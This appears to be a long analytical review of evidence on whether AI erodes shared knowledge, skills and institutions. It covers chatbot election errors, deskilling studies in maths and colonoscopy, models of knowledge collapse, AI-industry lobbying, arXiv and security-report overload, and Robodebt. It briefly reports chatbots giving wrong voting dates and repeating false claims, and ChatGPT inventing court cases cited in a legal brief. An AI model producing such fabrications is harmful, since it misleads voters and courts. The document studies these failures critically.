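The 13.9% includes errors that would not have stopped anyone from voting. In the same test, 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. If 12% of adults each asked one question, about 0.7% of all adults would have received such an answer. This figure is rough because people may ask several questions or check what they are told. It is still a lot of people, though these errors do not obviously favour either party.

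De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, got a similar result in June with different questions and six models. About 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate, and Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rate may well have been lower.

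The chatbots were much better at resisting political falsehoods than at explaining local procedure. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions on topics such as noncitizen voting or rigged machines, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with an ordinary search engine.

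That comparison is important because an error rate alone does not show damage. A voter who stops using a chatbot may turn to a search engine, a relative or a campaign leaflet, which are sometimes wrong too. A 14% error rate could be an improvement if AI replaces a worse source, but it is clearly a loss if AI replaces the official state website. We cannot learn which is happening more often from tests that cover only chatbots.

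### Trust and the liar's dividend

AI might also damage shared knowledge by making people disbelieve true things. The *liar's dividend* is what liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a politician recorded taking a bribe can say that the recording is a deepfake, a convincing AI-made imitation of a real person. This may work without convincing everyone, if voters know that deepfakes exist and become unsure whether the recording is real. Public warnings about deepfakes could therefore help liars, even as they protect people from actual fakes.

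Something similar happened with the Wedgewood polls. After the firm confessed, Talking Points Memo reported in a headline that the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, wanted people to know that the polls were "fake". One firm's fraud gave him a reason to cast doubt on honest pollsters too. But the fraud did not depend on deepfakes, and his comment does not show that anyone stopped believing genuine polls.

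An experiment could test the idea by showing people a genuine recording and letting a random subset hear its subject call it AI-generated. To attribute any loss of belief to AI, researchers would also have to compare that excuse with older ones, such as claiming the tape was edited. Even a clear result would show only that the excuse works once. The accumulative hypothesis also requires that people become less willing to believe good evidence as they hear the excuse more often.

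Simon worries more about a slower loss of trust. He argues that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations could harm democracy more than AI propaganda does. People in many countries already expect AI to make these institutions worse. If they come to believe politicians are using AI to rig elections, their trust could fall even if there is hardly any rigging.

This is close to the accumulative hypothesis, and it could matter in an emergency, when people have to decide whether to believe official advice. However, Simon presents it only as a possibility. He also thinks elected leaders who ignore the law are a much bigger threat to democracy than persuasive AI. If so, it would be hard to blame AI for a general fall in trust.

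### Changes over time

Most of this evidence comes from single tests, which can show a harm but not whether it is growing. The few repeated tests of chatbots have had mixed results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers to news questions in 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Such a rise can occur even if the chatbots' information has not become worse, because a chatbot that stops declining difficult questions will usually give more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

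By contrast, two chatbots improved in the States United Democracy Center's tests on election questions. Their error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, CyberScoop reported. But they still left a lot out, and ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor in 88.9% of cases.

Both series measure the quality of a product, not the state of public knowledge. People could check chatbots' answers less while the chatbots improve, or learn to ignore them if they get worse. To show epistemic degradation, researchers would have to test the public's own judgement repeatedly.

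A decline on such a test could have causes other than AI. For example, Simon describes trust in governments and news organisations as already low or declining in many countries before any further damage from AI. To attribute part of a decline to AI, researchers would have to compare people exposed to AI with similar people who were not. Velez and colleagues made that comparison week by week and found no growing effect, but they followed opinions on one policy for only eight weeks.

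## Loss of knowledge and skill

Someone with a chatbot can get an answer without learning how to work it out. If enough people did this for long enough, a society could lose skills it still needs, and then some of the shared knowledge that skilled people produce. The loss would matter to the accumulative hypothesis even if the chatbot's answers were always right, because people would be less able to cope when their AI systems failed.

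### Students who practise with AI

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this, with about 1,000 high-school maths students. Some practised with a chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest without AI. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not score detectably lower in the exam.

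*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In one experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three. The people who lost the assistant solved 71% of those three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for answers, who solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This last comparison is less reliable because people chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well on a pretest.

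That test came immediately after the practice, so it can't show whether the loss lasts. Fan describes two experiments with longer delays and conflicting results. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the AI for explanations.

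So the effect of AI on learning probably depends on whether students use it as a tutor or to avoid the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence of what students do when no researcher is involved. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen.

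Within three years of ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems had fallen by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and did not detectably change among the youngest pupils. In placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised, so they had probably not just become quicker at solving them.

They had also learned less. In supervised tests, the odds that a college student would answer a word problem correctly fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. A student who once had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance. The estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Fan includes this study in her review and still concludes that nobody can say whether AI is eroding learning across a whole population. That seems right for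 adults and for most subjects, but there is now fairly good evidence of a loss in college mathematics.

A much-discussed study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues provides weaker evidence. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that people in the study who wrote with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, and that most could not quote from their own essays. They also did worse than other participants when they later wrote unaided. But the study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means worse thinking.

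### Experienced professionals

The most cited evidence that AI can erode a skill people already have comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, and the doctors used it in only some examinations. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without the tool.

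Zhou points out that the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI. After they stopped, they did about as well as before they started, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between individual doctors. For both groups, the margin of error excludes a fall as large as the one in the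 Polish study, though the two studies counted slightly different growths.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once people go back to working unaided. A loss that fades within months would not build up over decades, but people would still be less skilled at first if the tool failed.

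*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October (Sánchez, 2026), treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs testing. The review does not include the Norwegian trial, whose results seem to justify that caution.

### When a lost skill matters

Few people today can shoe a horse, and this has not weakened society. A decline in people's ability to work without AI does harm only if they will have to work without it, or if they need the skill to notice when it is wrong.

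In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI may outweigh the loss of skill. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. Suppose using AI also lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when they work without it, as the Polish figures suggest. Patients would still benefit on average if AI were available in more than about 43% of examinations, because at that level the gain (8 × 0.43) roughly equals the loss (6 × 0.57).

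However, the average is the wrong measure for the accumulative hypothesis. A loss of 6 points in a few examinations a week is a minor problem. The hypothesis concerns a scenario in which the tools fail in every hospital at once, and so do many other systems whose human operators are out of practice.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, losing an ability, from never-skilling, never developing it. Never-skilling is probably worse in an emergency, because someone out of practice can usually relearn a skill faster than a beginner can learn it. One junior programmer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) expected never to be as good as people who had grown up without AI.

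AI can also teach skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people practised stitching a kidney wound while an AI system showed them an expert's movements. They still performed better than a control group in sessions without the guidance.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a mathematical model in which the loss of skill suddenly becomes drastic. H is people's capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of their tasks they delegate to AI. Leaving out a small term that lets people relearn from almost nothing, capability changes at the rate

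dH/dt = αH(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The α term represents learning. It includes (1 − D) because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and H because they learn faster if they already know something. The β term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others around them delegate. People who delegate therefore become less capable, which gives them more reason to delegate.

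Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with different values of K. Capability stayed above 0.8 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They therefore put a critical threshold near 0.85. To find the real value of K, they divided AI systems' scores on standard tests by those of human experts. This gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and around 0.95 for later models, so by this measure the world crossed the threshold about three years ago.

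There are good reasons to doubt the threshold. In the equations alone, the state in which people keep their skills disappears only when K reaches 1. The lower threshold comes from the simulations, where random variation makes some people dependent early, and it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the settings.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to evidence from four fields, but in each field they used a single measured decline and chose the rate of forgetting that reproduced it. For Bastani's students, a 17% decline over four sessions gives a rate of −ln(0.83)/4, or about 0.047 per session. Any decline can be matched this way, so a good fit is guaranteed. For colonoscopy they used the Polish result, while the Norwegian trial would have given a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

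Park and colleagues mainly test their model against mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores closely, but the data end in the year ChatGPT came out, and the study uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell gradually from 500 to 472, and the pandemic may be one cause. A gradual decline can't show that a sharp drop will follow. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is "a model-derived hypothesis".

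In the paper's simulation, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI leaves their capability at 0.31 instead of 0.16. The paper reports this as preserving 92% more capability, which is easy to misread because people still lose most of their skill.

In the model, such losses are almost irreversible because people with no capability can barely learn. But children start with very little capability and learn from teachers and books. So whether a society could relearn a lost skill depends on whether the shared knowledge behind it survives.

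### How shared knowledge could collapse

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model that shared knowledge directly in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. In the model, knowing the symptoms is useless to a doctor who does not understand the disease.

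A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient, and a little of what they learn reaches the rest of the profession. But the doctor's reward comes mainly from solving the case. If an AI system recommends the right treatment, the doctor has much less reason to make the effort, and the profession loses what the doctor would have contributed.

A simple version of the model, close to one that Kallel and El Louadi give, shows what could follow. Next year's stock of general knowledge is what survives from this year plus what effort adds:

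G(next year) = (1 − d) × G(this year) + A

Let G be the stock of knowledge, d the share of it that goes out of date each year, and A the amount that people's effort adds each year. The stock stops changing when A equals dG, so it settles at G = A/d. If 10% goes out of date each year and people add 8 units, the stock settles at 8/0.1, or 80. If AI halves their effort, it settles at 40. That is a serious loss but not a collapse, because the stock would return to 80 if people resumed their earlier level of effort.

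For a collapse, effort also has to depend on the stock. People have less reason to study a case when they have little general knowledge to apply to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort adds

A = 10G² / (G² + 1600)

A stock of 80 then stays constant, gaining 8 units a year and losing 8. A stock of 20 also stays constant, gaining 2 and losing 2. A stock between 20 and 80 grows until it reaches 80, while a stock below 20 shrinks towards zero. At 10, for example, it loses 1 unit a year and gains only about 0.6. Society can now end up in either of two lasting states, one with plenty of knowledge and one with none, and the threshold is 20.

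Now suppose AI reduces effort by the same percentage at every level of knowledge:

| Reduction in effort | High-knowledge state | Threshold for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| 10% | 66 | 24 |
| 15% | 57 | 28 |
| More than 20% | None | Collapse from any level |

At first, AI lowers the stock and raises the threshold. When the reduction reaches 20%, the two meet at 40. With any larger reduction, the high-knowledge state no longer exists. The decline could still be slow. With a 30% reduction, the stock would take about forty years to fall from 80 to 40.

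In the full model, a low-knowledge trap exists only if effort responds very strongly to the reward for learning, with an elasticity above 4. This means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than a third. The threshold is 4 because, when knowledge has almost run out, halving the stock cuts the reward for learning by about 29% and the effort needed to maintain the stock by three quarters. With an elasticity of exactly 4, actual effort also falls by three quarters, since 0.71⁴ is about 0.25. If the elasticity is higher, effort falls below what is needed and knowledge keeps shrinking. If it is lower, more accurate AI still reduces the stock, but the stock settles above zero.

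In this model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI makes them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company has a reason to make its product worse.

### What the model leaves out

Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI. They expect the response to vary, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect while other people study only to get an answer. The ALEKS records show that students' effort does respond, but the elasticity can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how much chatbots reduced the reward for studying. Homework also adds nothing to humanity's general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, whereas the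 figure of 4 refers to its response to the reward for learning, so measuring one would not settle the other.

Other critics point to sources of knowledge that do not depend on learners' effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, notes that the model has only one generation of identical learners. Real societies also have older experts who teach, check and pass on knowledge for the sake of their apprentices or their reputations, and AI does not remove those motives. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI itself can produce general knowledge.

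In the simple model, experts or AI add a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge each year. In the case where AI cuts effort by 30% and knowledge would otherwise fall to zero, adding 0.3 units a year makes the stock settle at about 3.5, which is still close to a collapse. If they add 1 unit a year, an eighth of what people added at the start, the trap disappears and the stock settles at about 57. Acemoglu and colleagues include AI-generated knowledge in an extension of their model and likewise find that the stock never reaches zero.

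Robbins's objection is convincing for the next few decades. After that, it depends on whether new experts replace today's older ones, who learned by doing the kind of work that beginners now hand to AI. If AI causes enough never-skilling, there will eventually be fewer people to play the grandmother's part.

Kallel and El Louadi's main example of AI as a source of knowledge is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. The case became much stronger in 2026. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how quickly, in principle, a computer can multiply very large matrices (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and outside researchers have re-proved the part that gives a faster method.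 AI now adds to general knowledge, at least in mathematics.

The assumption may be closer to the truth in other fields. A computer can check a proof, but somebody has to try a new way of running a school to find out whether it works. Acemoglu and colleagues draw a similar line between fields where machines can verify an answer and fields where checking is slow or costly. In their model, general knowledge is also available to everyone as soon as it exists, but in practice people have to learn it. AI could therefore produce many correct results while fewer and fewer people can use them without its help.

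### From public forums to private chats

The clearest sign that AI is reducing people's contributions to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

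Programmers may know as much as before. They still run into problems and solve them, but now often in a private chat. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, 12 of 13 accounts described a similar change at work, where junior programmers had stopped taking routine questions to senior colleagues.

Some of this change is harmless. If Stack Overflow already has a good answer, the public loses nothing when someone gets the same answer from a chatbot. But if the problem is new, its solution may stay in one person's chat history, where nobody else can find or correct it. Counting questions can't separate these cases, so researchers would have to compare how many new problems programmers solve in public with how many they solve in private chats.

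AI use is also making some knowledge easier to pass on. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that, to guide AI systems, they were writing down knowledge they had previously kept in their heads. This probably makes the knowledge easier to pass on only within the company.

A shortage of new human writing could also harm AI. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when developers train them repeatedly on the output of earlier models, because rare cases gradually drop out of the data, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. But developers can keep using the human text they already have. Acemoglu and colleagues cite later work in which adding AI-generated text to human data made training more efficient, while training on AI-generated text alone could make models worse. Mixing in human data therefore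 seems to prevent the worst of the problem, although old text lacks information about new developments, such as a new disease.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest a way to test whether shared knowledge is running down. If it is, AI's own advice should eventually get worse in the affected fields. Programming should be among the first, given what happened to Stack Overflow, yet AI has kept getting better at writing code. This is only weak evidence against a collapse, because a model can test its code by running it, so it depends less on human answers. A decline would be more likely to show up in a field such as medicine, where it can take years to find out whether advice was good.

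## Institutions captured or overwhelmed

Even a well-informed society needs institutions that act on what it knows, such as courts that reject bad arguments and regulators that stop dangerous products. An institution can lose the ability to do this through capture, overload or dependence, and different evidence is needed to show each one.

*Institutional capture* happens when a public institution comes to serve the interests it should be governing. A captured food inspectorate, for example, approves whatever the largest food companies want. It counts as captured if its decisions have shifted in the companies' favour because of something the companies did.

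*Overload* means that work arrives faster than an institution can check it. For example, honest food inspectors may have time to visit only one kitchen in fifty. A heavier workload counts as overload only if the backlog grows or more bad work gets through.

*Dependence* means an institution relies on a system it cannot inspect or replace. If the inspectorate uses a contractor's software to decide which kitchens are safe, the test is whether its staff could explain and reverse a decision, and carry on if the software failed.

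Overload and capture also need different remedies. Hiring more inspectors would help an overloaded inspection agency but do little for a captured one, because the new inspectors would work for the same managers.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors. Each of ten companies earns an extra $1 million a year, and each of their 10 million customers pays $1 more. Every company has a good reason to hire a lobbyist, but hardly any customer will campaign over a dollar, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

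Stigler also thought researchers could infer the purpose of a regulation from who gains from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. A law requiring seat belts enriches the companies that make them, even if legislators only wanted to save lives.

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a regulator:

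- an account of the public interest that evidence and argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. In *weak capture*, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. In *strong capture*, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it completely. Stigler worried mostly about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, which is what most critics of AI companies fear.

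Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. It is also stricter than the accumulative hypothesis requires, because a regulator that favours an industry through laziness protects the public no better than one the industry has deliberately captured. But anyone who blames the industry's money still has to show that the money changed something.

### Lobbying in Washington

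AI companies are paying for access. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* reports that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, including lobbying on subjects other than AI. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than 3,500 lobbyists worked on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Neither source shows that any official decided differently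 afterwards.

A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is a better test. Minkin reports in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that large technology companies strongly backed the ban, and that eight of them spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Five months later, President Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

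Federal AI policy moved towards what many AI companies wanted, but the evidence that they caused the move is weak. Issue One concludes that the 2025 lobbying "paid off". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also says that the industry's spending on the incoming Trump administration, which began in late 2024, produced clear "returns". But the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. An administration that wanted light regulation from the start might have done much the same without the money.

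### Election money

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Its spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

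Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if Leading the Future's money helped defeat Bores, it did not get the industry a friendlier candidate.

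The industry did poorly in the November elections. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's super PACs spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, backing the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories.

Crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). These totals make the defeat look bigger than it was, because more than $64 million of the losing money came from the crypto industry and went to one Senate race in Ohio. The AI groups' losses were much smaller, and the camp that wants more regulation had at least one win, in Colorado.

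AI super PACs that lose elections may still gain influence, because most of their money did not go to close races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to buy or reward their loyalty. Such a donation hardly affects the election but may affect how the winner votes later. To find out, researchers would have to compare the votes of members who received money with those of similar members who did not, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

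The split between the networks also makes the charge of capture harder to judge. The stronger safeguards Public First supports might serve the public, but they might also burden small companies more than Anthropic, which would be capture of the kind Stigler described. The content of the rules matters more than Anthropic's support for regulation, which is not evidence for either explanation. It especially matters whether the rules cost new competitors more than their safety benefits justify.

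### Influence that is harder to see

Companies can also shape policy before anyone drafts a law. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, nine mentioned the industry's control over information, and seven mentioned officials deferring to companies because of their status.

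This suggests that counting lobbying dollars misses much of the industry's influence. If officials discuss AI policy only in terms the industry supplied, nobody needs to lobby them to reject the alternatives. However, the interviews record only what experts believe happens. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting do not show that it works better than advocacy, or that it changed any particular decision.

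In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about major AI events for signs of influence. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, with techniques resembling those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Similar methods are a good reason to investigate, but they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. News articles also can't show how often attempts at influence succeed, because journalists report visible attempts more often than quiet failures.

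### More work than anyone can check

Overload is easier to measure than capture. AI has made it much easier to produce a scientific paper, a bug report or a legal brief, but somebody still has to check them. Even a small excess adds up. If moderators can check 40,000 papers a month and 42,000 arrive, the backlog reaches 24,000 after a year. The moderators then have to make authors wait, check less carefully or take fewer submissions.

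On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post scientific papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), describes the limit as a stopgap.

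arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In 2025 it began to require that computer science reviews and position papers pass peer review before submission, The Decoder reported. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit obviously AI-generated work, according to 404 Media. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). This standard protects honest authors from false accusations, but it does not keep out dull but competent papers that AI systems can write in an afternoon.

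The monthly limit did not stop the growth. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that submissions reached a record 42,152 in October. The limit affects only people who submit more than two papers a month, so the total can keep rising if AI allows many more people to submit one. But rising submissions do not prove harm, since some of the extra papers are good. To show that checking has got worse, researchers would have to compare the rate of serious errors in random samples of accepted papers from different years.

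Software security has a similar problem. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

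Some organisations now fix far more security flaws than they used to. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Elsewhere, fixes lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed (about 4%) and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

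That figure is a snapshot, and many of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them. The flaws existed before AI found them, so finding them does no damage in itself. The danger is that attackers can use AI to find the same flaws before anyone fixes them. A rise in the share of flaws still open a year after discovery would be much better evidence of overload than the size of the backlog.

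Courts have had to deal with citations invented by AI. In 2023, in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of similar cases from around the world, which listed more than 500 by November 2025.

Most cases in the database involve an error that somebody caught, so the total is a better measure of attempts than of damage. Courts are better protected than arXiv because the opposing side has a strong reason to check a brief and usually pays a lawyer to do so. This protection is weaker when the other side has no lawyer, or when a judge relies on a draft that one side wrote.

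A trial judge in a Georgia divorce case issued an order that relied on cases that did not exist. In June 2025 the state's Court of Appeals noticed, threw out the order and fined a lawyer in the case $2,500. Judges elsewhere have responded to invented citations with larger fines, referrals to professional regulators and rules requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Nobody knows how many invented cases have gone unnoticed, but someone could estimate the number by checking every citation in a random sample of rulings.

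### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

The best-documented failures of automated government predate today's chatbots. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings people reported with their tax records, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed only a yearly total, so a computer divided that total evenly across the year.

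Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports earning nothing while she claims benefits. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts her as working while she claimed and sends her a bill. To avoid paying, she has to prove what she earned, perhaps by finding payslips from years ago.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way might be unlawful, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled that it was. The scheme continued until a court case in November 2019 forced the government to admit that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The government later refunded or cancelled the debts. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. It had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed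 themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

The Dutch tax authority used a program to choose which childcare benefit claims its officials should examine. The program treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits over a small mistake, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021, but many families were still waiting for full compensation years later.

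Neither agency was dependent in the strict sense. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check on paper, and Australia continued to pay benefits after abandoning it. Officials could have stopped both systems much sooner. These cases are evidence that automation lets a bad decision harm many people before anyone reverses it. Proving dependence would require an agency that could not reverse its decisions, for example because it had dismissed its experienced caseworkers and its new staff had never learned to assess claims without the software.

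The corrections also came mostly from outside the agencies, from courts, journalists, members of parliament and the victims. An automated error would last longer in a country where those outsiders were captured or overloaded too.

### Whether AI harms institutions by its nature

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a much broader claim. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the free press. They think AI would weaken these institutions even if everyone used it as its designers intended, because of its *affordances*, the uses that its design encourages.

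Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, so an institution's expertise fades. They argue that it also hides decisions people should be debating. If software decides which medical bills an insurer pays, patients may never learn which rule was applied and so cannot argue against it. They also argue that AI isolates people from their colleagues, while institutions need people who trust one another and can disagree productively.

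Their claim about expertise rests partly on the idea that AI "can only look backwards" because it learns from existing data. This is a good criticism of a program that uses records of past cases to predict who will commit fraud, but it is wrong about AI in general, as the new proof about matrix multiplication shows. The evidence on skill is also mixed, since the maths students' chatbot did no detectable harm when it gave hints instead of solutions. If a design change can remove most of the harm, the harm is not inherent to AI.

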